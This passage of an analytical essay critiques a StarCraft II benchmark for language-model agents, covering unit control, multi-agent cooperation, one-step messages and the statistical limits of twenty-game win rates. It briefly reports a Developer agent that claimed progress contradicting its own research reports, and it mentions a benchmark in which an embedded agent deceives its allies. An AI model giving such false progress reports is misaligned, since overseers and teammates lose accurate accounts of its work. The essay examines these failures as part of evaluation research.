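Wu and Hu never remove the episodic memory on its own. They argue that doing so would leave an agent much like Chain of Summarization, from Ma, Mi and colleagues' *Large Language Models Play StarCraft II*, and they compare EpicStar with the scores in that paper. At level 5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, EpicStar won 57.5% of its games and Chain of Summarization won 55%. With GPT-4 Turbo, which played only 20 games because of its cost, the figures were 75% and 60%. At level 6 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, they were 15% and 8.3%.

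The older agent does have some memory, though, because it condenses a series of recent observations into a summary before it decides what to do. Wu and Hu also used maps new to the 2024 season, and they removed some fixed routines from the attack and defend commands so that the agent could use those commands more flexibly. Ma and colleagues played only 20 games with each model at level 5. Any of these factors could account for a gap of a few percentage points.

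The bank of records also gives the agent more than memory, because it contains winning moves from a program that could already beat stronger opponents than those in the test. EpicStar used about 75,000 tokens (the units of text a model processes) per game, against 518,000 for the older agent, which suggests that stored moves replaced much of the model's own decision-making. Using those moves is closer to following a playbook than to remembering which transport flew north ten seconds ago. To measure the two separately, an experiment would switch the bank and the earlier observations on and off independently, keeping the maps, command scripts and number of model calls the same. It would also include a version that replays the bank without a language model.

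## Army battles as tests of unit control and cooperation

In tasks 4 to 7, the model commands an army and has one minute of game time to destroy another one. All four tasks have the same skill labels, unit abilities and multi-agent cooperation. Li and colleagues report these win rates at level 1, with kill/death ratios in brackets:

| Model | Task 4 | Task 5 | Task 6 | Task 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
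| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% (0.38) | 8% (0.61) | 0% (0.28) | 72% (1.29) |
| GLM-4-Plus | 0% (0.38) | 10% (0.60) | 0% (0.30) | 55% (1.03) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% (0.34) | 25% (0.75) | 0% (0.33) | 45% (0.93) |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% (0.39) | 20% (0.62) | 0% (0.30) | 40% (1.02) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% (0.33) | 15% (0.59) | 0% (0.31) | 30% (0.71) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% (0.18) | 5% (0.48) | 0% (0.14) | 25% (0.71) |
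| Llama 3.1 405B | 0% (0.28) | 10% (0.56) | 0% (0.32) | 15% (0.47) |
| GPT-4o | 0% (0.46) | no score | no score | no score |

GPT-3.5 Turbo again played 50 games of each task, and the other models played 20 each. No model won any of the 190 games of task 4 or the 170 games of task 6, so win rates can't show which models are better at those two tasks. The models won 21 of 170 games on task 5 and 78 on task 7.

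### Blinking wounded Stalkers out of the fight

Task 4 has twelve Stalkers against fifteen Roaches and possibly a Ravager. A Stalker with 10 health left does as much damage as a healthy one, so keeping wounded Stalkers alive preserves the army's firepower. The standard technique is to Blink a Stalker to the rear shortly before it dies. The Roaches then have to start on a fresh target, and the wounded Stalker can return to shoot from behind the others, because Stalkers have a longer range than Roaches. Li and colleagues report that the models rarely used Blink this way, even though the game knowledge in the prompt mentions it, and attribute the zero win rate to this.

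How badly the Stalkers need the technique can be estimated from a smaller fight. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval Augmented Learning*, a follow-up from the same team, set four Stalkers with Blink against five Roaches, which is exactly a third of task 4 without the Ravager. By their figures, the Stalkers have 88% of the Roaches' total health and 69% of their damage per second. A simple model of attrition, Lanchester's square law, assumes that every unit can shoot from the start and that each army's damage falls as its units die. Under that model the weaker side is wiped out, and the share of the stronger side that survives is

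$$\sqrt{1 - 0.88 \times 0.69} \approx 0.63.$$

Standing still and shooting would therefore lose all twelve Stalkers in task 4 and kill five or six of the fifteen Roaches. With Stalkers valued at 175 resources and Roaches at 100, the kill/death ratio would be about 0.27. This estimate is crude and ignores the Stalkers' longer range, but it provides a baseline for the published ratios. Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.18, did worse than standing still. GPT-4o, at 0.46, did clearly better but still fell well short of winning, killing the equivalent of at most ten Roaches a game.

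GPT-3.5 Turbo won six of 20 games (30%) in the smaller fight, but only one of 20 (5%) when a Ravager replaced one of the Roaches, although total health and damage hardly changed. Ravagers can fire a delayed shot that hits an area from beyond a Stalker's range, which may explain the drop. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about 9% of the time.

The same model won none of its 50 games of task 4, where the odds were nearly the same. If task 4 does include a Ravager, that could be one reason. Another could be that the follow-up used a revised harness. Scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. On task 1, for example, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 58% of its games in the original and 35% in the revision.

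The limit on orders could also contribute to the zero result on task 4. If the task has the limit in the sample prompt for task 2, the model gets three actions a second for its single team of Stalkers. One attack order for the team leaves two actions for Blinks, enough for half of a four-Stalker army but only a sixth of a twelve-Stalker one. The next attack order for the whole team also calls back any retreating Stalker. The limit may have been looser in the follow-up, where the printed prompt for a different Stalker fight allows five actions per half second. Rerunning task 4 with twelve actions per step would show how much this limit contributes to the zero result. A scripted player that Blinks every Stalker below a quarter of its health would test whether the task can be won. Li and colleagues say it "can easily be completed", but they report no such baseline.

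Advice learned from play helped only a little in the fights where Stalkers could Blink. In the follow-up's method, the model proposes tactics, tries them, judges each by the game state one step later, and adds the resulting advice to its later prompts. After 25 practice games, GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate rose from 30% to 50% against the Roaches and from 5% to 15% with the Ravager. In a fight between three Stalkers and three Zealots, where the Stalkers could not Blink, it rose from 35% to 95%. One possible reason for the smaller gains with Blink is that a Stalker gives up a few shots when it Blinks, and the benefit comes several seconds later, when it is still alive. A method that looks one step ahead will tend to undervalue Blinking. Li and colleagues acknowledge this general weakness but don't apply it to Blink.

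### Aiming area damage at a crowd

Tasks 5 and 6 add weapons that hit everything within a small circle. In task 5, three Disruptors can each fire a Purification Nova, a ball of energy that explodes among the enemy. In task 6, six High Templar can cast Psi Storm, which damages whatever stays under it and can kill any number of Zerglings and Banelings at once. Both weapons also hurt friendly units, so the best target is an enemy with many others around it and none of the player's own army nearby. Sentries can raise Force Fields, temporary barriers that hold ground units in place, although the Ultralisk in task 6 can break through them.

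Li and colleagues found that the models in task 5 knew the Nova did a lot of damage but fired it at already injured units. Much of the damage was wasted on enemies that a few ordinary shots would have killed. The prompt may have encouraged this by telling the models to concentrate fire, for example on the most vulnerable enemy. That rule is sensible for Stalkers shooting at Roaches but poor advice for a Nova, because the most vulnerable enemy is often nearly dead and may be standing alone.

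The rule is even worse in task 6, where the enemy has 96 small units. A Stalker does 13 damage per shot to a Zergling, which has 35 health, so three shots are enough to kill it. If all twelve Stalkers fire at the same Zergling, nine of the shots are wasted, so a model that followed the prompt exactly would use only about a quarter of its Stalkers' firepower. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Replaying the task without the rule would be an easy way to test whether it contributed to the zero.

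Some area attacks missed because the model used the wrong coordinate system. In one example, an agent with High Templar had orders to go to [32, 32] on the minimap, the small overview of the whole map. When it met enemy units, it cast Psi Storm but confused minimap coordinates with screen coordinates. The storm landed in the wrong place and wasted 75 energy.

This mistake is easy to make and hard for the harness to catch. Minimap coordinates run from 0 to 64 and screen coordinates only to about 23, so every valid point on the screen is also a valid point on the minimap. The pair [12, 15] could mean a spot near the middle of the current view or one in a far corner of the map, depending only on the name of the action.

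A miss of this kind is a problem with notation, and the model may have correctly identified where the storm should go. The harness's action list also includes a version of Psi Storm that takes an enemy's tag instead of a point, so removing the version with coordinates would eliminate this error. If High Templar then hit large groups and the army started to win, the original score of zero would be partly due to notation errors. If the storms landed on enemies but hit only one or two at a time, the model would be choosing poor targets.

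Coordinate errors are a less likely explanation for mistakes with the Disruptors. The only Nova action on the list targets a unit by its tag, so a model that wastes a Nova on a dying Roach has selected that Roach as the target.

### GPT-3.5 Turbo's lead on task 7

Task 7 gives the model the most expensive army of the four, built around flying warships. GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the oldest models in the table, won 36 of 50 games, while Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger and generally stronger model, won 3 of 20. If the two were equally good at this task, a gap that wide would occur less than once in ten thousand tries.

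Llama 3.1 405B's kill/death ratio shows that it lost about twice as much as it destroyed, so it was mostly losing fights. If it had instead kept its army safe and run out of time, it would have lost little.

Otherwise, the results support fewer conclusions than the ranking suggests. The three Llama models won 5, 6 and 3 games in order of size, but these differences could easily be luck, so there is no good evidence that size hurts. GPT-4o, which did best on task 4 and near the top on task 1, has no score here. The models also rank very differently on tasks 5 and 7, even though the two tasks have the same labels. GPT-3.5 Turbo is second from the bottom on task 5 and first on task 7, and the rank correlation is only about 0.1. Seven models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely, but the result doesn't support the idea that both tasks measure one skill.

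The most plausible explanation, judging from the other tasks, is that task 7 favors models that tend to attack, but this is conjecture. The harness lists ability actions for the Mothership and the Stalkers but none for the twelve Carriers, Tempests and Void Rays. Those ships contribute by shooting, which, as in task 3, needs no orders once enemies are in range. A model that sends them forward and leaves them alone could do well, while one that keeps repositioning them would interrupt their fire. Llama 3.1 405B won every game of task 3, where staying near the workers seems to be enough, but did poorly at raiding in task 1. GPT-3.5 Turbo had the opposite profile. Across the seven models, win rates on task 7 have a rank correlation of about 0.5 with task 1 and about −0.4 with task 3. A tendency to attack would produce this pattern, but correlations of this size often arise by chance with so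 few models.

A script that orders the whole army to attack once and then does nothing would test whether a single attack order can explain GPT-3.5 Turbo's score. If the script won 70% of its games, that order would be enough to explain the score, and the other models' lower scores would measure how much their commands hurt their armies' performance.

The follow-up has more cases of newer models doing worse than GPT-3.5 Turbo, on different tasks. Without learned advice, GPT-3.5 Turbo won 35% of its games in both the Adept raid and the fight between three Stalkers and three Zealots. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, won 25% and 20%. DeepSeek-V3, the general-purpose model on which R1 is based, won 5% and 0%. Li and colleagues suggest that long reasoning from incomplete or wrong knowledge makes decisions worse. Their baseline results don't fit this explanation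 well, since V3 reasons less than R1 but won fewer games. After practice, V3 did win more games than R1 on both tasks, but only one more out of 20 each time. Something in this harness seems to hold back both DeepSeek models.

### Whether the armies lost for lack of cooperation

Task 4 is labeled as a cooperation task, but a single agent commands all twelve Stalkers, so a score on it can't show how well language-model agents work together. The label may be a mistake, since Li and colleagues list the task as single-agent in their text, as does the project's README. It may also be a habit from earlier research, since in SMAC each Stalker would be a separate agent.

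Tasks 5 to 7 have several agents. In task 5, separate agents command the Stalkers, the Colossi, the Disruptors and the Sentries. Task 6 also has four agents, with the Archon and the High Templar in place of the Colossi and Disruptors. Task 7 has only three, and one of them commands the Carriers, Tempests and Void Rays together. Task 7 thus divides its army the least, and it also has the best scores. Cooperation could be the hard part, but task 7 also has a different army and enemy, and it depends less on abilities.

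In the conference version of their paper, Li and colleagues name inefficient collaboration as one of the main problems. They observed that agents had trouble dividing up targets and timing their attacks and retreats, with or without a commander agent. They don't publish separate scores for the two setups.

A published example of poor collaboration shows why failures are hard to diagnose from the win rate, which counts every defeat the same way regardless of its cause. In the example, an army's Disruptors retreat from the enemy before firing a single Nova. If the agent controlling them had information that the Stalkers were holding the line and retreated anyway, cooperation failed. But an agent that commanded only Disruptors could make the same mistake by overestimating the danger or overlooking that a Nova was ready. The agents may also have agreed on a plan that arrived too late, since messages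 take a step to deliver.

Agents can also look coordinated without cooperating. All the combat agents have the same rule about concentrating fire, so two that see the same wounded Ravager may both shoot at it without having agreed to. When they see different parts of the battle, they can choose different targets while following the same rule.

The obvious control is to give the army from task 5 to a single agent, but nobody has published that run. The harness could support it, because one agent commands mixed armies of up to five teams in the battles adapted from SMAC. The enemy, the time limit and the number of actions per team would stay the same. Task 5 suits this comparison better than task 6, where the result would be uninformative if both versions scored zero.

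If the single agent won 60% of its games where four agents had won 20%, this would be good evidence that the original score depended on cooperation. It would show that the model can aim and choose targets well enough to win, and that it lost more games with four agents because the army was divided. If both versions won about 20%, the more likely causes would be problems that one agent shares with four, such as wasted Novas or an enemy that is too strong. Training agents to cooperate would then be unlikely to help much.

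The single agent might also do worse, because it would have to read every team's observations at once and write up to twelve orders in one reply, while each specialist reads only about its own units. A lower score would suggest that dividing the work helps because it shortens the prompt. The multi-agent result would then be evidence of how much text a model can handle, and only weak evidence about teamwork.

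Even if the single agent did much better than the four specialists, the reason would be unclear, because it would also see more than any of them did. A third version could keep the four agents but show each of them the whole battle. If they then did as well as the single agent, their earlier problem would have been a lack of information. If they still did worse, the problem would be agreeing on what to do.

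A script that analyzes saved games could help answer part of the question sooner. For each defeat, it could count how many enemy and friendly units each Nova hit, how often two agents shot at the same target, and how many seconds passed between the Stalkers' first shot and the first Nova. A Nova that hits six Roaches after the Stalkers are dead suggests bad timing between agents. If the Nova goes off on time but kills only one injured Roach, that suggests bad aim, a mistake a lone agent could also make.

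## An attack on two fronts as a test of planning and communication

Task 8 is the only one of the eight tasks with communication or planning in its label. The agents have 90 seconds of game time to defeat 15 Roaches, 3 Ravagers and 4 Queens and kill at least seven workers. Li and colleagues explain in the first version of their paper that they left the task out of their tables because no model could complete it. The revised version gives no scores for it either, so the benchmark has no result that distinguishes models on these two skills.

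### How the second front works

The agents start with twelve Stalkers, two Warp Prisms, eight Warpgates and 1,600 minerals. The Stalkers are probably too weak to win alone. No model won task 4, where twelve Stalkers face fifteen Roaches and possibly a Ravager. The enemy in task 8 is slightly stronger than the one at task 4's hardest level.

The agents can improve their odds by spending their 1,600 minerals on Zealots. A Zealot costs 100 minerals and no gas, so they can buy sixteen, exactly two rounds from eight Warpgates. Every other unit they could produce costs gas, and the paper's unit list for this task doesn't include any gas. At the game's usual prices, the enemy army is worth about 2,700 resources and the Stalkers 2,100. Sixteen Zealots would raise the Protoss total to 3,700.

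The Warp Prisms determine where the Zealots appear. Each one can carry up to four Stalkers over the enemy's lines. It can also switch to "phasing mode", in which it stays in place and projects a field where Warpgates can put new units. Eight Zealots can then arrive beside the workers while the Stalkers keep the enemy's army busy elsewhere.

If task 8 uses the paper's general list of agents, this takes four of them:

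1. The Warp Prism agent flies a Prism behind the workers and switches it to phasing mode.
2. The Developer, which handles production, orders Zealots near that Prism, using the Prism's tag.
3. The Zealot agent, which is inactive until there are Zealots, sends them at the workers.
4. The Stalker agent holds off the army, neither attacking so early that the Stalkers die before the raid nor so late that time runs out.

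The second step is an obvious place for communication. The printed observations for the Developer give unit counts but no individual unit tags. They come from a stage of the game before Warpgates, so the harness may add the tags later. If it doesn't, the Developer needs a message from the Warp Prism agent before it can put a Zealot in the right place.

There may also be a fault in the harness. The paper's action list maps the order for producing a Zealot near a given unit to the game function for a High Templar, which requires gas. This is probably a copying error in the table, because a simpler version of the order has the right function. If the code had the same error and the agents had no gas, the order would always fail. Anyone rerunning the task should first check the code for this error.

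A win wouldn't prove that the agents had planned an attack on two fronts. The victory condition doesn't require the attacks to overlap, so the agents could send all sixteen Zealots into the main battle, win it, and then attack the workers. Only the time limit discourages this. Comparing when the first worker and the last Roach died would show which plan the agents had followed.

### What a double victory condition does to a score

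Suppose a model beats the army in 40% of games and kills enough workers in 40%, and the two results are independent. Its win rate is then

$$0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16,$$

and the probability of twenty straight losses is $0.84^{20}$, or about 3%. At 30% for each part, the win rate is 9% and the probability of twenty straight losses is about 15%. A model that is moderately good at both halves could therefore score zero in twenty games, the usual number in this benchmark. Luck is a weaker explanation when several models fail. Two models at 30% per part would both lose all their games only about 2% of the time.

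The two parts are unlikely to be independent, though. Zealots that are killing workers can't help the Stalkers, so success on one front may make success on the other less likely. A model that put everything into one front or the other in each game could win each part in 40% of games and never win both. But a beaten army can't protect the workers, so beating the army may also help the raid. If every victory over the army led to a successful raid, the model would win 40% of its games. Success rates of 40% on each part could therefore go with any win rate from 0% to 40%.

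Partial scores would remove much of this uncertainty. Here are invented results for three models that would all score 0% on task 8:

| Outcome in 20 games | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the army and killed seven workers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Beat the army only | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Killed seven workers only | 16 | 8 | 0 |
| Neither | 4 | 3 | 20 |

Model A can raid but can't win a battle, and that failure has little to do with planning. Model B has managed each, but never both in the same game. If success at one were independent of success at the other, it should have won three or four games, so the likely problem is how it divides its forces. Model C's problem could be almost anything, including a fault in the harness.

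The real models may have been most like Model A. Claude 3 Haiku won 90% of its worker raids with two Adepts in task 1, while every model lost every game of task 4. If the models were also unable to win the battle in task 8, the missing scores are not evidence of how well the agents planned or communicated.

A further comparison would keep the starting units and the time limit but require only one of the two goals. A model that won 60% of games with either goal alone but 5% with both would have trouble pursuing both goals at once. A model that never beat the army, even when it could use every Zealot in the battle, would need better unit control or an easier enemy before the task could test its planning.

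The higher difficulty levels mostly make the raid harder. Level 2 adds three Spore Crawlers, which are fixed defences that shoot at flying units such as Warp Prisms. Level 3 also removes one of the two Prisms. These changes would help researchers study how agents adapt a plan, but only with a model that can win at level 1.

### Messages that last for one step

Each agent's observation lists the teammates it can write to and what each is responsible for. Incoming messages appear in an agent's next observation under the sender's name.

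Researchers can use this system to organize agents as equals or in a chain of command. The full games printed in the paper have a Commander, whose prompt tells it to direct its subordinates through messages rather than give orders to units itself. The system prompt tells agents to complete the tasks their superior assigns.

A message seems to stay in view for only one step. Each query starts without a transcript, and the printed logs show only the messages newly received at each step. Suppose the Warp Prism agent announces at second 5 that the raid will start at second 20. The Stalker agent can read this at second 6, but not at second 7 unless an agent repeats it. The agents can keep a plan in view by restating it at every step, which means up to 90 times if task 8 uses one-second steps. A model that plans well but doesn't repeat its plan would therefore look like one that can't plan.

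### A commander and a developer who keep agreeing

The paper prints sample messages from full games, but none from task 8. In one example, the Protoss side has 20 Zealots and 3,230 unspent minerals after seven and a half minutes. The Commander asks the Developer to train more Zealots faster. The Developer has the resources to train four Stalkers or eight Adepts instead, and both are on its list of valid actions. It trains Zealots, orders one more supply building, and reports that this will keep up the pressure on the enemy.

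Li and colleagues blame both agents: the Commander for requesting more Zealots when it already had too many, and the Developer for following the request without mentioning the alternatives or asking for permission to train something else. Neither agent pointed out that the side had only three Gateways, the buildings that train Zealots, and that two of them were busy. With that many unspent minerals, the side needed more Gateways far more than it needed another request for Zealots.

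A longer exchange shows a worse failure. When enemy Mutalisks appeared, the Commander asked for more Zealots, which can't hit flying units like Mutalisks. It then told the agent in charge of the Zealots to keep "focusing fire on the Mutalisks", and that agent repeatedly confirmed that it was. In the printed extracts, the Commander first requests Zealots against flyers at step 90, and the Developer first reports producing Stalkers, which can hit flying units, at step 175. At ten seconds per step, as in the sample prompt for full games, that is a gap of about 14 minutes.

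Some of the reports can't have been true. At step 75 the Developer wrote that it was warping in Zealots, which a player can do only after researching Warp Gate technology. At steps 105, 145 and 155 it reported that this research was under way. In the printed messages, the Commander never asks about the contradiction.

Li and colleagues conclude in the revised paper that agents trust their teammates unconditionally. These examples support a weaker claim, that the agents rarely objected or checked. The Developer had instructions to carry out its superior's tasks, so it may have trained Zealots on request out of obedience rather than trust. The Mutalisk orders may reflect poor knowledge of the game, since another example shows the Zealot agent trying to attack a Raven, which also flies. The contradictory research reports come closest to showing misplaced trust, but without a transcript the Commander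 could not compare a message from step 75 with one from step 105.

Separating these explanations would require a planted false message. For example, a teammate of equal rank could report that the enemy has no flying units while the recipient's own observation lists three Mutalisks. An agent that believed the message over its own observation would be trusting too much, and neither rank nor memory could explain the error. *SMAC-Talk* (2026) includes a related test in small StarCraft battles, where an embedded deceiver tries to mislead its allies using only messages. The benchmark covers four models from the Qwen3.5 family.

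### Turning messages off, delaying them and scrambling them

Li and colleagues designed the harness so that researchers can easily disable communication. The simplest experiment is to run task 8 with and without it, using the same models. If the results don't change, the agents' messages aren't helping, and a high score would not be evidence of communication. The comparison should use a team without a Commander, because a Commander acts only through messages, and disabling them would also remove one of the decision-makers.

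If the score did fall, the information in the messages might still not be the cause, because writing "the Stalkers should wait for the raid" could help the sender think even if nobody reads it. A scrambled condition can test this. The agents write messages as usual, but the harness delivers messages from the same moment of a different game, with the tags changed to match units in the current one. This keeps the length and style of the prompts but makes the content of the messages wrong.

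If agents did as well with scrambled messages as with real ones, they would probably be ignoring the messages they received. If they did worse than with no messages, they would be acting on false information, which is the most direct evidence of excessive trust this design can give. A score close to the one without messages would be harder to interpret. The agents might have noticed that the messages made no sense, or the benefit of writing messages might have offset some of the harm from reading scrambled ones.

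Delaying messages would test more narrowly whether the agents plan ahead. Messages already arrive one step late, and the harness could hold them for another three, five or ten steps. A plan that gives a time and place, such as a raid at second 40, should still work after a five-second delay if it is sent early enough, but an order to attack now should not. If even short delays ruined the results, the agents would be directing each other from moment to moment rather than following a plan.

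All of these experiments need a score above zero. Turning off the messages, for example, can't lower a 0% win rate. Partial scores or an easier enemy, perhaps one without the Ravagers and Queens, would help.

A task can also be designed so that agents can't pass it without communicating. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) does this outside StarCraft. In one of its scenarios, a team has to choose between two landing sites, and only the ground liaison has a report that floodwater covers part of the runway at one of them. The control tower can't see the flooding and lists the site as clear. Google's Gemini 4 Argon leaned towards the flooded site at first. It asked for updates, got a vague answer, and then asked the liaison directly about private notes on either site. The liaison shared the report, and the team switched sites. Argon passed all six runs.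 That is a small sample from one scenario, but a pass is much easier to interpret than a win on task 8, because the decisive fact was available only from a teammate.

### Four agents finish Minecraft

The same model has worked in a team on a far longer task. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four agents at Google DeepMind defeated the Ender Dragon, the final enemy in a game about gathering materials, building and surviving. They started with nothing in a randomly generated world and took 27 hours and 14 minutes.

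The agents played by writing short JavaScript programs that controlled their characters through Mineflayer, a standard software library for Minecraft. After each program, they read a text report of what had happened. Their instructions about the game were one paragraph long and let them decide how to divide the work. They could talk through the game's chat and keep notes in a shared memory. They wrote 2,783 programs, sent 229 messages and died 605 times.

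Some of those messages did what the StarCraft agents' messages failed to do. Ten minutes in, one agent proposed a division of labour, and another answered with a different plan within a minute. Later, an agent drowned while carrying all twelve items needed to open the portal to the dragon. It and a teammate told a third agent exactly where the items were and when they would disappear, and the third agent collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. One agent burned to death and, a second later, reported that it was bringing back blaze powder, a necessary ingredient. A teammate pointed out the contradiction within three minutes. The StarCraft Commander never challenged the Developer's research reports in this way, though it also lacked the Minecraft agents' lasting memory.

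The agents were still slow to use some fairly basic knowledge. Crystals on top of tall pillars heal the dragon, so players normally destroy them first. The team opened the portal after about 13 hours, but it took until about 21 hours in for one agent to point out that the crystals were restoring the dragon to full health and work out how to reach them. Faldor and colleagues report that the model knew a great deal about Minecraft from its training. As with the Phoenixes in task 2, the agents didn't always act on what they knew about the game.

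This run shows that a team of language-model agents can now divide up work, pass on urgent information and pursue one goal for more than a day, so the old failure on task 8 probably doesn't reflect a general limit of such agents. It is better read as a result about models from 2023 and 2024, in a harness that discards messages after a step, on a task whose battle may have been too hard for them anyway.

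It doesn't follow that Gemini 4 Argon would win task 8. In Minecraft, players respawn after dying, and the dragon alone killed the agents 69 times before they won. In task 8, dead Stalkers don't return, and a failed attack counts as a loss. The Minecraft agents sent about one message every seven minutes. At that rate, most games of task 8 would end before any agent sent one. Their median program ran for 33.5 seconds, more than a third of task 8's time limit. They also played on Easy difficulty, and Mineflayer gave them information that human players can't see, including blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

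The run also does not show that the team needed to communicate. Faldor and colleagues describe a single run, with no comparison team that played without chat or shared notes. They also cite a community project in which one Claude Opus 5 agent defeated the dragon by itself on the harder Normal setting, though it had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools. Teamwork may have saved time or rescued this attempt, but one agent can evidently reach the same goal with enough help from its tools.

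A direct comparison would run a 2026 model on task 8, first with the original harness and then with notes that last the whole game. If it won often in both versions, the old models were probably the main problem. If it won only with lasting notes, the one-step messages would be a large part of the problem.

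## What three difficulty levels and twenty games per task can support

Rerunning task 8 with a modern model would give a win rate whose reliability depends on the number of games played. Li and colleagues used 20 games per task for most models and 50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was cheap and could handle many queries at once. They don't publish margins of error, but readers can calculate them from the number of games.

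### The margin on a score from twenty games

A model that wins 18 games out of 20 has a win rate of 90% in those games. Its true win rate, meaning the share it would win over a very large number of games, may be different. The Wilson interval is a standard estimate of where the true rate lies. If a model wins a share $p$ of $n$ games, the limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}},$$

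with $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval. If researchers repeated an experiment many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For 18 wins in 20 games, the formula gives

$$\frac{0.9 + 0.096 \pm 1.96\sqrt{0.0045 + 0.0024}}{1.192} \approx \frac{0.996 \pm 0.163}{1.192},$$

or about 70% to 97%. The simpler textbook formula, $p \pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, works badly here. It puts the upper limit at 103%, and for a model with no wins it gives a margin of zero.

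| Games won | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 16 of 20 | 80% | 58% to 92% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 39% to 78% |
| 29 of 50 | 58% | 44% to 71% |
| 1 of 20 | 5% | 1% to 24% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 16% |
| 0 of 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

A model that lost all 20 games could still have a true win rate of 16%. The eight models together lost all 190 games on task 4, which is stronger evidence and puts the upper limit for their pooled win rate at about 2%.

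With twenty games per task, even a wide gap between two models may be due to chance. On task 1, Claude 3 Haiku won 18 games and o1-mini won 12. If the two were equally good, a gap at least that wide would occur about 6% of the time (Fisher's exact test). Nine models make 36 pairs, so one or two gaps on a task could pass the usual 5% test by chance. The highest of nine scores also tends to be partly luck, so Claude 3 Haiku would probably score somewhat below 90% in a rerun.

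Task 1 clearly separates two groups of models. The five that won more than half their games won 89 of 130 together, while the other four won 16 of 80. Choosing the dividing line after seeing the scores exaggerates the gap, but the difference is still far too large to be luck. The order within each group is much less certain.

An experiment needs about 80 games per model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true win rates of 60% and 80%. At one decision per second, 80 one-minute games require up to 4,800 queries per model, compared with up to 1,200 for 20 games.

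These intervals also cover only the variation in a model's results when it replays the same scenario. A model that wins 70% of raids with two Adepts might win far more or far fewer from a different starting point, and repeating the original raid wouldn't help predict which.

### What the scores say about model size and reasoning

Li and colleagues conclude from these scores that, in general, a model needs enough parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to make decisions. They also conclude that improving a model's reasoning does not lead to a "linear improvement" in its decisions.

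The three Llama 3.1 models belong to one family and differ mainly in size. Over tasks 1 to 7, the 8B model (8 billion parameters) won 23 of 140 games, while the 70B and 405B models won 31 each. A difference of eight games could be luck, but the kill/death ratios show the same pattern. In tasks 4 and 6, which no model won, the 8B model's ratios were 0.18 and 0.14, while the larger models' were all between 0.28 and 0.33. The 8B model probably was worse, though it is hard to say how sure to be without the scores of individual games.

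The 70B and 405B models won the same number of games, but these scores don't show that making a model larger stops helping after 70B, and Li and colleagues don't claim that they do. On task 1, the 405B model won six games and the 70B model won three, and on task 7 those counts were reversed. Equally good models would differ by at least that much on a given task about 45% of the time. Neither model won a game on tasks 2, 4 and 6, and together they won 39 of 40 on task 3. A difference could show only on the other three tasks, where the 405B model won 11 of 60 games and the 70B model won 12. These numbers are compatible with a true gap of 12 percentage points in either direction.

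For the second conclusion, Li and colleagues compare GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o, which they treat as models of different reasoning ability. They point out that GPT-4o did best in most experiments but won no games of task 4. But a task that no model can win can't show whether better reasoning helps.

On the four tasks GPT-4o played, it did better than the other two models, with the highest win rate on tasks 1 to 3 and the highest kill/death ratio on task 4. The best support for the conclusion is task 3, where GPT-4o mini won none of its 20 games and the older GPT-3.5 Turbo won 19 of 50. That gap is too wide to be luck. But the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, and "linear" has no clear meaning without a numerical scale for reasoning ability.

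A stronger claim would be that models trained to reason at length before answering do no better at these tasks. The only such model in the table, o1-mini, has scores for just two of them. It won 12 games on task 1 and none on task 2, compared with 16 and 2 for GPT-4o. On task 1, the 95% interval for the difference runs from 44 percentage points worse for o1-mini to 8 points better. Both models won too few games on task 2 for it to add much evidence. The same team's later DeepSeek runs add some, but they used a revised harness.

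### What the difficulty levels change

This table shows what each level changes in tasks 1 to 7 and how GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model with published scores at all three, performed:

| Task | Change at level 2 | Further change at level 3 | Win rates, levels 1 / 2 / 3 | Kill/death ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 Zerglings added | Adepts lose their attack-speed upgrade | 58% / 5% / 0% | 1.23 / 0.56 / 0.39 |
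| 2 | 1 Spore Crawler added | Phoenixes lose their range upgrade | 4% / 0% / 0% | 0.13 / 0.04 / 0.05 |
| 3 | Faster transports | No Photon Cannon | 38% / 5% / 0% | 6.63 / 3.31 / 1.99 |
| 4 | 1 Ravager and 1 Queen added | 1 Ravager, 1 Queen and 1 Overseer added | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0.38 / 0.34 / 0.31 |
| 5 | 1 Ultralisk added | 2 Swarm Hosts added | 8% / 0% / 0% | 0.61 / 0.52 / 0.40 |
| 6 | 2 Ultralisks added | 4 Queens added | 0% / 0% / 0% | 0.28 / 0.20 / 0.26 |
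| 7 | 4 Queens and 2 Infestors added | 3 Hydralisks, 2 Corruptors and 2 Brood Lords added | 72% / 25% / 0% | 1.29 / 0.98 / 0.62 |

Ultralisks are huge melee units, Infestors can disable or take over other units, Swarm Hosts produce short-lived attackers, and Overseers are unarmed scouts.

The higher levels probably had fewer games than level 1, because win rates of 5% and 25% would mean 2.5 and 12.5 wins in 50 games. In 20 games, they would mean one win and five wins. Even with so few games, the drops from level 1 to level 2 on tasks 1 and 7 are too large to be luck.

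The steps between levels differ in size from task to task. In task 1, four Zerglings, worth 100 resources, cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's win rate from 58% to 5%. In task 7, the extra enemies are worth about 1,100 resources at the game's usual prices, yet the model still won a quarter of its games. Level 2 reduced its odds of winning (wins divided by losses) by a factor of about 26 in task 1 and about 8 in task 7. Both factors are rough, and one more win at level 2 of task 1 would have halved the first. A model that can win at level 2 of one task but only at level 1 of another is therefore not necessarily better at the first.

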